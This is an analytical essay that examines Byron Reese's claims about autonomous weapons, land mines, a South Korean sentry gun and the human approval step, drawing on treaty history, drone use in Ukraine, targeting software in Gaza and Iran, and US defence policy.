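# Byron Reese on robots, autonomous weapons and AI in warfare

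## Reese's optimism about technology and the problem of war

Byron Reese is a technology entrepreneur and author from Texas who writes, mostly hopefully, about the long-run effects of computing. Reese's book *The Fourth Age* (2018), on robots and artificial intelligence, includes a short passage on weapons that choose their own targets. Reese expects armed forces to adopt such weapons and expects attempts to ban them to fail. In *Infinite Progress* (2013), Reese had predicted that technology would end war. The two positions are hard to reconcile, though not flatly contradictory, mainly because Reese also remarked in 2018 that robots could make war more common.

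An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, gave nearly the same definition on a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. People design, build and release the weapon, which then searches the battlefield and picks targets according to its programming. About 40 militaries have deployed weapons with some of this ability since the early 1980s, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, from March 2026. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic fire when too many missiles come in at once.

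None of this requires a machine that thinks like a person. In an episode of *AI Minute*, a series of very short talks from the research company Gigaom, Reese uses "narrow AI" to mean an AI that can do a certain task. A general AI could also do things it wasn't trained to do. In a 2018 interview for *This Much I Know*, a podcast from the investment firm Seedcamp, Reese gave a Nest thermostat as an example of narrow AI and Commander Data of *Star Trek* as one of general AI. He sees no evidence that anyone can build a Commander Data, and he lists war among the questions that narrow AI already raises.

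### The end of war in *Infinite Progress*

Reese grew up on a small farm in east Texas, studied economics and business at Rice University, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1990s to work in technology. Reese helped to build several companies and then sold them. In *Innovation officer optimistic about role of technology, Internet in our future*, del Valle (2013) reported that Reese was then chief innovation officer at Demand Media, an online publisher, and had written *Infinite Progress* in the evenings over six months. Reese later ran Gigaom, which advises businesses on new technology, and hosted its interview podcast, *Voices in AI* (Gigaom, 2017).

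*Infinite Progress* has a section for each of five evils that Reese expects technology to end: ignorance, disease, poverty, hunger and war. War comes last because Reese builds on the earlier sections, arguing that people who are educated, healthy, fed and prosperous have less to fight over. *Silicon Gospel* (2013), a hostile review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, counts 43 further "developments, dynamics, and new realities" that Reese adds in four groups. They include Facebook, as a force for peace, and the spread of English until everyone shares a language. The New York Journal of Books' review of *Infinite Progress* highlights a different kind of evidence, that military service now matters less to a successful career. *Polyanna on Steroids* (2020), a later reader's review, reduces the section to the economic argument that trade and shared industry tie countries together until war is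 too expensive for anyone. Reese concludes that war "will fall out of favor".

Reese wanted this taken as reasoning rather than hope, and compared the book's structure to a logician's proof. The comparison is too generous, because true premises guarantee a proof's conclusion, while forty-three tendencies toward peace can all be real and still be outweighed by something stronger. One candidate is ideology, which *Polyanna on Steroids* says "will always trump prosperity." A government or movement that fights for faith, territory or revenge may start a war knowing exactly how much damage it will suffer. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* complains more broadly that Reese concedes that technology solves only technical problems, then redescribes nearly every problem as technical. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in advance praise on NetGalley's *Infinite Progress* page, called the book an antidote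 to the gloom of most writing about the future.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Bracing Views' *The End of War?* notes that more than a few thinkers had expected progress and the rule of law to bring peace in the twentieth century. A historian wrote the original essay in November 2013, some months after Reese's book came out, and reposted it ten years later, when wars were under way in Ukraine and Gaza. Those wars count against the idea that trade and social media were already making war obsolete, but they do not refute Reese, who set no near deadline.

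Reese remained confident in the technology itself. In another undated *AI Minute* from Gigaom, Reese said that arguing against narrow AI is like "making a case for ignorance", because AI basically means studying data about the past to make better decisions. Reese gave Seedcamp much the same argument in 2018. The argument works less well for weapons than for medicine or crop yields, because better information helps people reach whatever goal they already have. An army that knows more about where its enemies sleep can better decide how to kill them. Taken literally, the remark about ignorance covers autonomous weapons, which are narrow AI, but Reese did not take it that far. In the Seedcamp interview, Reese declined to "uniformly defend every application of technology" and named the effect on warfare as one of the "real problems".

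### The passage in *The Fourth Age*

Reese's fullest treatment of the subject is *Use of Robots in War* (Reese, 2018), an excerpt from *The Fourth Age* that Gigaom published on June 7, 2018. In the book, the excerpt follows a long discussion of automation and jobs, and Reese introduces war as the second area where people argue about robots. The excerpt is brief, and the surrounding chapter may qualify its claims.

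Reese begins by saying that metallurgy, the stirrup, gunpowder, aircraft and the atomic bomb each changed how people fight, and that robots will change it again. Reese then reports the main argument for autonomous weapons, which is that they may kill fewer civilians because a robot follows its instructions exactly, while a tired or frightened soldier can make a fatal mistake in a split second. Reese writes that this "may well be true" but that armies want the weapons for three other reasons: they will do their missions better than human soldiers, rivals may be building them, and they will reduce casualties on the side that uses them.

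Reese cites no documents for these motives, but other writers support two of them. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), a paper on military uses of autonomy, lists longer endurance, wider reach and greater distance from enemy fire among the advantages, which together reduce friendly casualties. Members of the military also express the wish to spare soldiers. A review in American Scientist of a book by P. W. Singer, who writes on military robots, quotes a US Navy chief petty officer who was relieved that nobody has to write to a dead robot's mother. The same review gives a counterexample, a soldier who ran through heavy gunfire to rescue a damaged robot.

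Reese's central question is whether a machine should be free to make the "kill decision," Reese's term for the choice to attack a particular person. Reese treats this as the only question because "no one doubts that we can." Reese mentions Stephen Hawking's fear of an AI arms race and the scientists who signed an open letter calling for a ban. Turning from ethics to forecasting, Reese compares autonomous weapons with land mines, lists systems under development, including a South Korean sentry gun, and explains why a ban would be hard to define and enforce. Reese predicts that bans will probably fail and that fear of a rival's lead will push countries to build the weapons.

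Reese never answers the question "Should we?". That partly fits the book's plan, which Reese described to Seedcamp as a guide to other people's assumptions that leaves out the author's opinions. But Reese does give an opinion about what will happen. The passage mostly argues that autonomous weapons are coming, though a reader can easily think Reese favors them. Reese even claims to be "eager to be proved wrong" about people's willingness to use more discriminating killing machines.

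### How robots could make war cheaper to start

Reese writes that sparing soldiers has a "chilling side effect" in that "it could make warfare more common by lowering the political costs of it." Of his remarks, this single sentence fits worst with *Infinite Progress*. He repeated it in an *AI Minute* for Gigaom but did not develop it further in either place.

A Common Dreams article (2009), also on Singer's book, had already warned that robots would make wars easier for politicians to start, even while saving lives. The argument is that governments hesitate to send soldiers abroad because they expect deaths to bring funerals, protests and lost votes at home. Replacing the soldiers with machines weakens that restraint, although the war may be just as destructive for the country under attack.

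Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, developed the remark into a full argument. In their account, when a strong country attacks a weak one with autonomous weapons, few of its own people die, so it meets less opposition at home. The weak country, unable to inflict heavy casualties on the invader in battle, may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. Countries of similar strength may risk limited clashes between machines because they expect few losses, and those clashes could then escalate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that an army with few humans present has few witnesses, which makes war crimes easier to hide.

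They also grant their opponents the assumption that autonomous weapons obey the basic rules of war and kill no more civilians than human armies do, though they think it optimistic. Their worry still grows as the weapons improve, because a better robot replaces more soldiers. Better engineering therefore cannot fix the problem, so they disagree with anyone who hopes that more accurate machines will.

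Whether robots reduce total deaths in war depends on both how many civilians they spare, as in the claim Reese reports, and how many more wars they cause, which is the side effect he fears. Nobody has reliable figures for either. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a war kills 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 10,000 other people. If robots cut the attacker's losses to 100 and change nothing else, deaths per war fall from 11,000 to 10,100, and a rise of only nine percent in the number of wars wipes out the gain. If the robots are also more precise, as their supporters claim, and halve the other deaths to 5,000, each war kills 5,100 people, and the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose.

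There is little direct evidence that autonomous weapons make countries more willing to start wars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, refers to studies suggesting that countries start conflicts more readily when they can rely on autonomous systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their argument on earlier scholarship and took no measurements of their own. Few historical cases test the idea clearly. The United States had more than 5,000 drones over Iraq and Afghanistan by 2008, according to *American Scientist*, but it also had large numbers of troops there, and both wars had begun years earlier.

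The US war in Iran in 2026 is a weak test of whether AI makes it easier to go to war. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss it as the first full-scale AI war, with key details hidden from the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Palantir's Maven software speeds up the choice of targets there. But faster targeting is not the same as replacing soldiers, and the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the US military can soon build AI into physical machines on a large scale. Nothing in either account shows that AI made the decision to go to war easier. The secrecy does fit the warning from Simmons-Edler and colleagues about wars that the public cannot see.

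Public opinion may instead restrain leaders. *Adopting AI* (2023) compared US surveys from 2018 and 2020 and found low support for autonomous weapons, lower than for using AI in cyber defense. A leader who sends robots to war might lose votes for using them, even if doing so saves soldiers. But average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 on the survey's scale when the question described a situation of high importance to US national security. Leaders usually describe their wars that way, so this restraint could weaken when it matters most. The surveys also asked about the weapons themselves, and people who dislike a weapon may still prefer using it to sending their children to war.

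A more direct challenge comes from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he argues that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. If the arsenal deters an attacker, no war starts, even if AI makes fighting easier. Luckey and Simmons-Edler could both be partly right. Deterrence works only if the enemy fears the outcome, and a powerful country has little to fear from a weak one. An arsenal that kept the great powers from fighting each other could still make it easier for each of them to attack small countries.

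Simmons-Edler and colleagues want countries to keep substantial numbers of humans on the battlefield, working alongside the machines. This follows from their argument, but it is hard to ask, because it exposes soldiers to death partly so that their deaths will discourage the government from fighting. An army that feared a rival's robots would also be reluctant to keep its soldiers there unless the rival did the same.

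### Whether the two books fit together

Reese has not publicly reconciled the two books in any detail, but comes closest in an undated *AI Minute* from Gigaom on creation and destruction. Reese argues there that progress happens because most people prefer to create and together outpace those who destroy, but that AI may let the destructive few act "at a devastating scale". Reese sees no easy answer. This hopeful view of history allows for catastrophe, but only addresses the danger from a small number of destroyers. The remark about political costs concerns elected governments and ordinary voters, the people Reese's optimism relies on.

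A better reconciliation is possible, though it is not Reese's. It assumes that a government goes to war when the expected gain exceeds the trade and wealth it would lose plus the political damage from its own dead. *Infinite Progress* is largely about the economic loss growing, while the 2018 remark is about the political damage shrinking. Both can happen at once, and the result then depends on the enemy. Between rich countries that trade heavily, the economic loss is large and war should become rarer. Against a poor country that trades little with the attacker, the economic loss was always small and the political damage was the main restraint, so war becomes easier. On this reading, Reese was right about some wars in 2013 and about others in 2018, but the promise that war will end does not hold.

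Another of Reese's principles is that making a person do a job a machine could do is dehumanizing, which seems to favor sending robots to fight. But in the Seedcamp interview, Reese also saw some merit in the view of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early chatbot in the 1960s and came to think that machines have no moral capacity and should not do some kinds of work. Reese was talking about caregiving and did not say whether the same objection applies to killing.

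Reese has also considered the opposite of the 2018 view. In an *AI Minute* for Gigaom on the theme "what if I'm wrong?", Reese wondered, as a contrarian exercise, whether the argument over AI in war is just another argument about war, and whether AI changes nothing. The remarks with known dates all come from 2013 to 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the US war in Iran, so they do not show what Reese thinks of either war.

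## Land mines as simple machines that kill

Reese expects people to accept killer robots because they already accepted the land mine. He finds the debate over whether machines should make kill decisions "somewhat disingenuous", because in a sense machines have made them for over a century. Someone buries a mine and leaves, and it explodes when anyone steps on it, soldier or child. Reese calls this "a rudimentary form of AI" with a single rule: if something weighs more than fifty pounds, explode.

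Reese then imagines improving the mine in small steps. If a company sold a mine that could tell a child from a soldier by weight or length of stride, Reese argues, armies would use it because it would be more effective. For the same reason, they would use a newer model that sniffed for gunpowder before exploding. Further improvements like these would produce a robot that picks its victims with no human involved. Reese thinks people are unlikely to reject "more discriminating killing machines", since they already accept drones, missiles and bombs, which are also imprecise.

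Reese hopes this prediction will prove wrong. But partway through, Reese also makes a moral claim by asking of the improved mine, "And that would be better, right?" The prediction could be true even if the moral claim is false, since armies often buy weapons that make nobody safer.

### What sets off a mine

Reese's figure of fifty pounds is too high for a typical anti-personnel mine. The American M16 goes off under 8 to 20 pounds (3.6 to 9 kilograms) of pressure, according to VVAA, an Australian veterans' group. The Soviet PMN-2 needs 11 pounds (5 kilograms), according to *PMN-2 Anti-Personnel Mine*, a page on the enthusiast site Russian Warrior. Almost any child old enough to walk weighs more than that. A mine with a fifty-pound threshold would spare many small children, so it would already count as one of the improved models.

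The mistake doesn't weaken Reese's argument, because real mines are cruder than the one in the book and armies laid millions of them anyway. The first improvement is less sound. A mine responds to force rather than weight, and a moving person presses down much harder than a standing one. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* recounts research with Loughborough University which found that someone running, skipping or climbing down from a truck could exert far more than the equivalent of 150 kilograms. That research concerned mines meant for vehicles, but a mine meant to spare children would have the same problem, because a running ten-year-old might press harder than a soldier treading carefully. Even a mine that measured weight perfectly would still be set off by adult civilians, who outnumber soldiers.

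### The Mine Ban Treaty and the countries leaving it

Reese concedes that a treaty bans land mines, but says their long use suggests that people are comfortable with "a fair amount of collateral damage". The treaty weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and to destroy those they have, according to the text provided by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* gives the legal definition, which covers any mine built to go off because someone touches it, comes near it or is present. The definition excludes mines meant for vehicles, even those with devices that set them off when someone tampers with them.

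This definition applies however sophisticated the mine is. A mine that exploded only for adults who smelled of gunpowder would still explode because a person was there, so a member state could not use it. The definition does not cover a mine that a soldier watches and fires by hand, because the victim doesn't set it off. Most of the world's governments have therefore already given up Reese's improved mines along with the crude ones. This is a real but limited counterexample to Reese, since nobody was offering those governments a mine that spared children.

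The campaign for the treaty also began with poor odds. Mary Wareham, who worked on it and later coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Robots That Kill* that people called the campaigners utopian and that more than eighty countries stockpiled mines. Even so, 122 countries signed the treaty in 1997. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, counted 166 countries in the treaty and 31 outside it.

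Russia, Myanmar and the United States never joined the mine ban treaty, though the US was long the largest donor to mine clearance and related work, as Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* (2025) notes. Instead of accepting a ban, the US opted for mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, as two Australian defense researchers, Galliott and Scholz (2018), point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. This choice fits Reese's account better than anything else in the treaty's history.

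It is hard to say how many casualties the treaty has prevented, because nobody can count accidents that didn't happen. Norwegian People's Aid's *Anti-personnel mines* reports that two decades of demining cleared at least 2,880 square kilometers and destroyed more than 4.6 million anti-personnel mines, and says that this "undoubtedly" saved tens of thousands of lives. That seems plausible, but it comes from an organization that clears mines. According to Landmine Monitor, 31 member states have finished clearing their land since 1999.

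Even so, mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of the casualties were in two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). Syria's figure rose by more than 50% as civilians returned home after the Assad government fell. The yearly totals mostly follow wars and their aftermath, so they are a poor measure of whether the treaty works.

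Five European members then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on June 27, 2025, to take effect six months later. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia or are near it, and they gave the security situation as their reason for leaving. By October 2026 Finland was planning to acquire a million mines, and Overton (2026) expresses dismay at this in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*. Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow this, and ABC News reports that Ukraine has been using mines.

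Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that withdrawals from the treaty signal resolve more than they add a useful defense, and that the mines may hurt these countries' own citizens more than they hurt any invader.

The five withdrawals from the land mine treaty show that governments will drop a restraint when they fear a neighbor, which is close to what Reese expects of military AI. They don't support the point about collateral damage, because governments that accepted the ban for years and left only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine were not necessarily comfortable with maiming civilians. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined in the meantime, and the treaty still binds 162 countries.

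### From a better mine to a robot

In a podcast summarized by The Cove, an Australian Army site, Paul Scharre distinguishes automatic, automated and autonomous weapons, but admits that the lines between them blur. For Scharre, an autonomous weapon is essentially one that makes its own targeting decisions. A mine's pressure plate hardly does that. The person who buried the mine made the only real choices, which were whether to use it and where to put it.

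Reese's "in a sense" is still fair, because no human looks at the victim before a mine explodes. Anyone who objects to killer robots only for that reason should also object to mines, and Wareham, at least, has campaigned against both.

One advantage of a mine's simplicity is that people can predict what it will do. Even a faulty mine stays where it is, so soldiers can map a minefield and fence it off. Galliott and Scholz warn that deep-learning systems, by contrast, cannot easily track their own reasoning, which makes them hard to question or supervise. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Scharre called such systems brittle, meaning that they tend to fail badly in situations their rules or training data didn't cover, and an enemy will look for those situations.

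Reese's chain of small improvements has a larger flaw. Each new mine in the series kills only some of the people the old one would have killed, so every step looks like an obvious gain. The robot at the end, unlike the mines, can go and find people who would never have walked into a minefield. It also replaces a soldier, who might have held fire, whereas each improved mine replaced only a worse mine. Someone could agree that every model is better than the one before and still deny that the robot is better than the soldier.

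Scharre gives an example of what a soldier's judgment adds. As an Army Ranger in Afghanistan, he was watching a man who might have been a goat herder or a fighter coming to ambush his unit. The man sat on the edge of a cliff, talking to someone Scharre couldn't see, perhaps over a radio. Scharre moved into a position to shoot. Then the man started singing, which seemed to Scharre a very odd way to report on an enemy patrol, and after a few more minutes Scharre left. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he found it hard to imagine a machine making the right decision in that situation.

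Scharre expects machines to become better than people at some parts of identifying targets. Engineers can train a system on thousands of images to tell whether someone in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake, because that question has a correct answer. Whether the person with the rifle is an enemy depends on the place, since in some areas civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. Reese's gunpowder-sniffing mine would kill those civilians, and better sensors alone won't solve this problem. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that newer AI systems might be able to reason about such things, but that he would be very cautious about relying on them.

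### Whether robots would spare civilians

Robots that follow protocol exactly would spare civilians, as proponents claim, only if the protocol is a good one. A robot ordered to shoot every adult in a village would do so without tiring or refusing.

Galliott and Scholz defend a version that avoids much of this difficulty. Under their proposal, minimally-just AI, or MinAI, people choose the target and the software can only call off the attack, for instance if the weapon's camera unexpectedly picks up a Red Cross symbol or someone surrendering. They say it might prevent a missile from hitting a Red Cross facility, for example, or a guided bomb from hitting a bridge as a passenger train crosses. They think "maximally-just" designs, which would reason about everything the laws of war permit, are more likely to introduce fatal errors of their own. Galliott and Scholz also argue that a total ban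 on AI in weapons would rule out the useful kind along with the dangerous kind.

One objection is that fighters will paint red crosses on their trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the software reacts only to protected objects that the planners didn't expect. They also address the finding that image-recognition software is easy to fool. One team altered stop signs so that a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed limit sign. A second team showed the altered signs to a system that first had to locate them in the scene, as a real weapon would, and the system recognized them every time. Galliott and Scholz concede that the question needs more research.

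Their proposal is persuasive within limits, but most civilians don't wear a red cross or live in a hospital, so MinAI would fail to protect many of the people whom war kills. The proposal also supports only the early part of Reese's series, where a weapon gains the ability to hold back. Galliott and Scholz are openly wary of machines that work out for themselves whom they may kill.

Scharre's best argument for military AI is historical. In the Second World War, bombers had to drop enormous numbers of bombs to hit one bridge or factory, and they wrecked whole cities. Laser and GPS guidance changed that, and Scharre believes that civilians suffered less as a result. Some Americans even came to expect drone strikes to kill no civilians. AI could continue the trend, but Scharre says this depends on the military trying to spare civilians, and some militaries try to kill them.

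The usual reply is that a weapon that does less harm each time may be used much more. Scharre gives the Gatling gun as a warning. Its inventor saw the bloodshed of the American Civil War and hoped that a gun which automated firing would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield, and so fewer deaths. The opposite happened, and the machine guns that followed contributed to the huge casualties of the First World War. The example shows that an inventor's good intentions can fail badly, but it is weak evidence about precision, because the Gatling gun fired faster rather than more accurately. Scharre's history of guided bombs suggests that greater precision can reduce harm.

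A weapon that is ten times safer per encounter still does more harm overall if there are more than ten times as many encounters. In an invented example, 100 civilians encounter a crude type of mine, which harms all of them. A better mine harms only 10 in every 100, but the army trusts it and lays it so widely that 1,200 civilians encounter it, and it harms 120 of them.

An increase of that size is plausible for drones. Scharre notes that 10,000 remotely piloted drones need about 10,000 pilots, whereas one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous ones, and that copying the software costs almost nothing.

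### Evidence from Gaza and Iran

The AI that has drawn the most attention in recent wars recommends targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. Because this makes it different from an autonomous weapon, its record can't be applied directly to this question.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. They said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

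If the officers' account is right, the software made it possible to attack far more people, much as the critics of precision fear. But people decided how many civilian deaths the army would tolerate, and a more accurate system under the same policy would still have killed many bystanders. Nobody can tell from the officers' account how many civilians would have died if analysts had drawn up the lists by hand.

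Even less is public about the US war in Iran in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's account of Maven is evidence that the software speeds up the choice of targets, which could lead to more careful strikes or just more strikes. No public figures compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI in either war, so the claim that AI has spared civilians is unproven.

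## A sentry gun that asks a person before firing

Reese writes that a South Korean company is already selling a $40 million automatic turret that finds people by itself and warns anyone within two miles to turn around and leave or be shot. A person has to approve each kill decision, but only because customers demanded it. Reese concludes that someone can remove the approval step "with the flip of a switch," and that eventually someone "undoubtedly" will.

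### The Korean turret and the Russian robot

Reese doesn't name the turret, but the description fits the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean firm DoDAAM. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it. The gun has a daylight camera and a thermal one, and can supposedly lock on to a human-sized target 3 kilometers away by day and 2.2 kilometers away at night, so Reese's two miles is about right for daytime. It recognizes people by their heat and movement, so it can't tell a soldier from a farmer. It can reportedly detect explosives under someone's outer clothing.

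The turret can also question people and warn them aloud. Reese says that it does this "in accordance with international law," which slightly oversimplifies the law. The laws of war require a warning before attacks that may affect civilians, and only when circumstances permit. Still, warning everybody makes sense when the gun can't recognize civilians.

Reese's figure of $40 million for one gun is doubtful. He repeats it in Gigaom's *AI Minute* and gives no source in either place. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* describes a turret that weighs 120 kilograms without its weapon and carries a heavy machine gun or a grenade launcher. According to TechSpot, the US Marine Corps awarded an initial prototype contract of $6.2 million for the Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun of similar size. StrategyPage (2020) describes the Korean gun as part of a larger security system for bases and borders. The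 $40 million may be the price of such a system, or DoDAAM's total sales.

Reese has the history of the approval step roughly right. SIPRI, relying on a 2015 BBC article, reports that DoDAAM originally intended the gun to do everything itself, from detecting a person to firing. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DoDAAM gave it three modes. In one, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to shoot. In another, the gun acts alone while an operator watches and can overrule it. In the third, nobody supervises the gun live. New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2*, an early article about the turret, mentions a manual mode, so the buyers may have wanted a stronger lock on a mode the gun already had.

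According to DoDAAM, all the users had set their guns to require approval. Reese makes too little of this. The users could have turned the requirement off, but they had asked for it and they kept it on. They probably had practical reasons as well as ethical ones, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates use the gun to guard air bases and infrastructure, where most of the people walking past are their own.

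Reese's other example, a Russian robot that can "detect and shoot a human from four miles away," is harder to check because he names neither the robot nor its maker. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a survey of arms makers by the Dutch peace organization PAX, covers two Russian ground robots of the period, the Uran-9 and the Marker. The Uran-9 is a small robotic tank that Russia used in Syria. The Marker takes its targets from the sight of a soldier's weapon or works by remote control. PAX doesn't mention a four-mile range for either.

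Four miles is about 6.4 kilometers, more than twice the distance at which the Korean turret can detect a person in daylight. A heavy machine gun is accurate to only about two kilometers, so a robot would need a missile or a small cannon to hit people at four miles. The figure is probably the distance at which the robot's radar can detect something, not the distance at which it can shoot. Reese's broader point, that Russia was working toward more autonomy, is better supported. PAX quotes the Russian research agency behind the Marker as expecting combat robots to do more by themselves while the operator's role gradually shrinks.

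### Whether someone will turn off the approval step

In his remark about the switch, Reese makes one claim about engineering and another about what armies want, then treats the outcome as certain. The engineering claim is the easiest to defend. In the Super aEgis II, the approval step is a setting. The Orbiter 1K, an Israeli drone that dives onto its target and explodes, can also work with or without a human decision, according to PAX. Israel Aerospace Industries sells the two options as separate products. The Harop has a person in the loop, and the Harpy detects and attacks radars by itself.

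Some weapons have no such switch. SIPRI found only two other sentry guns, and both could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took over. The Estonian company Milrem told PAX that the software on its armed ground vehicle only steers between waypoints and around obstacles, so "it's simply not possible to autonomously target." An army that wanted this vehicle to choose targets would have to add new software and test it. With its approval step switched off, the Korean turret could fire on its own but would still be unable to recognize a civilian.

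Armies have good reasons to remove the need for human approval, including speed. Reese heard this argument on Voices in AI from Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Speaking personally and as a pacifist, Kambhampati said that weapons already have a lot of autonomy and that people can't keep up with some of the decisions, which makes the human presence "mostly illusory." He worried more about "stupid autonomy" than about adding intelligence to weapons that already act by themselves, and he couldn't see where to draw the line between autonomous weapons and others. Reese didn't challenge this and moved on to jobs. But Kambhampati had said earlier in the interview that image-recognition software makes mistakes no human would, which seems a good reason to keep a person in charge of all these weapons, including the intelligent ones.

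The argument from speed is convincing for a ship under missile attack but much less convincing for a sentry gun. Someone walking at 5 kilometers an hour takes 36 minutes to cover the 3 kilometers from the edge of the turret's daytime range to the turret. Unless the person appears from cover nearby, the operator has plenty of time to look.

A shortage of operators is a better reason. StrategyPage says that each operator handles several Super aEgis II guns, which works on a quiet night but might not during an attack. Drones make the problem worse. PAX describes a US research program that aimed to use swarms of 250 or more robots in cities. If 250 robots each attacked a different target, and one operator spent 20 seconds on each target, the time Israeli officers described in Gaza, approving them all would take 83 minutes. An army with such a swarm would be tempted to have the operator approve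 the whole attack at once. The approval step would remain, but it would no longer mean that a person had looked at each target.

Jamming and broken equipment are a third reason. StrategyPage reports that a remotely controlled machine gun failed during a border incident in 2020, and that the South Koreans blamed a "system problem." A weapon that needs permission to fire is useless when nobody can reach it, but designers can still choose to have it do nothing when it loses contact. According to SIPRI, Trophy, an Israeli system that protects vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets, reportedly shuts off if it loses contact with its operator while on an unmanned vehicle. Whether an army accepts this shutdown depends on what it loses while the weapon is idle.

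None of this makes it inevitable that armies will remove the approval step. Reese gives no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong however long armies keep it. The scope of the prediction is also unclear. If Reese means only that some army will let some machine attack without approval, that was true before 2018. The Harpy was one example, and another was Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that searches an area for armored vehicles and has no mode in which a person approves the target. But these weapons look for radars and armor, while Reese is writing about the choice to kill a particular person. If Reese means that every approval step will eventually be removed, the turret's customers are evidence against it.

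Arms makers were also more hesitant than Reese's account suggests. Eleven of the 50 companies that PAX surveyed responded, and four of them clearly explained how they would keep their technology out of lethal autonomous weapons. The British firm QinetiQ said its policy prohibited any system able to fire without human intervention, and the German industry association had called for a binding ban. But companies with good policies were likely to be the ones that answered a peace group's survey. PAX was working to prevent these weapons, yet its forecast was close to Reese's. It expected an arms race to push less responsible firms to remove the human unless governments agreed on a ban.

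### Drones in Ukraine that lose their radio link

The war in Ukraine has tested the argument about jamming. Both sides jam the radio signals that control small attack drones, so manufacturers have added software that steers the drone for the last part of the flight. The operator picks a target on a screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone keeps flying toward it even if the signal drops.

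The idea is older than Russia's full-scale invasion. PAX describes the Warmate, a Polish exploding drone that needs no operator once someone has indicated the target. In 2017, a year before Reese's book came out, its maker agreed to supply Ukraine with an undisclosed number of them.

A drone of this kind doesn't fulfill Reese's prediction, because a person still chose the target. SIPRI makes the same distinction for guided missiles, most of which use autonomy only to find and hit targets that people have already assigned. But the operator loses the chance to reconsider. If a soldier on the screen drops his rifle and raises his hands, an operator with a working link can turn the drone away. The Warmate has an abort function, but an operator can't send the command when the signal is jammed.

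A drone that loses contact before anyone has picked a target is a harder case. It can crash, fly home or select a target itself, and the last of these would make it an autonomous weapon. Selecting a target takes more than image tracking, because the software must find a target and judge whether it is legitimate. Going from tracking to selection is still tempting, because a crew that has lost the drone's signal has little to lose by letting it search.

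Blanchard, who studies military AI at SIPRI, goes further in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* and says the war has made autonomous weapons "a battlefield reality." Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with PAX, reports that armies are testing "increasingly autonomous weapons" in battle and that companies have abandoned their own red lines, a marked change from the assurances PAX collected in its earlier survey. But "increasingly autonomous" can include a drone that only finishes an attack its operator began. These findings are good evidence that the human role is shrinking, but weaker evidence that armies routinely let machines choose whom to kill.

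### American policy and Mark Gubrud's criticism

Reese quotes Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, who said US policy "pretends to be cautious and responsible" while clearing the way for rapid development and early use of autonomous weapons. The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

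Gubrud is right that this permits a lot. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require anyone to approve each attack. A commander who sends a weapon into an area after concluding that it will find only enemy tanks there might have exercised an appropriate level of judgment. The Pentagon can answer that its procedures provide the caution. The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. However, it exempts some kinds of weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

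"Early use" has less support. The Marines' Bullfrog works much like the turret in Reese's book. It detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then waits for an operator to approve firing. TechSpot observes that software now does almost everything except give that approval. The Marines want the gun for shooting down drones, but TechSpot says it also appears able to target people. Years after Reese predicted that the approval step would end, an American company was still building it into a new gun, under a policy that didn't strictly require it.

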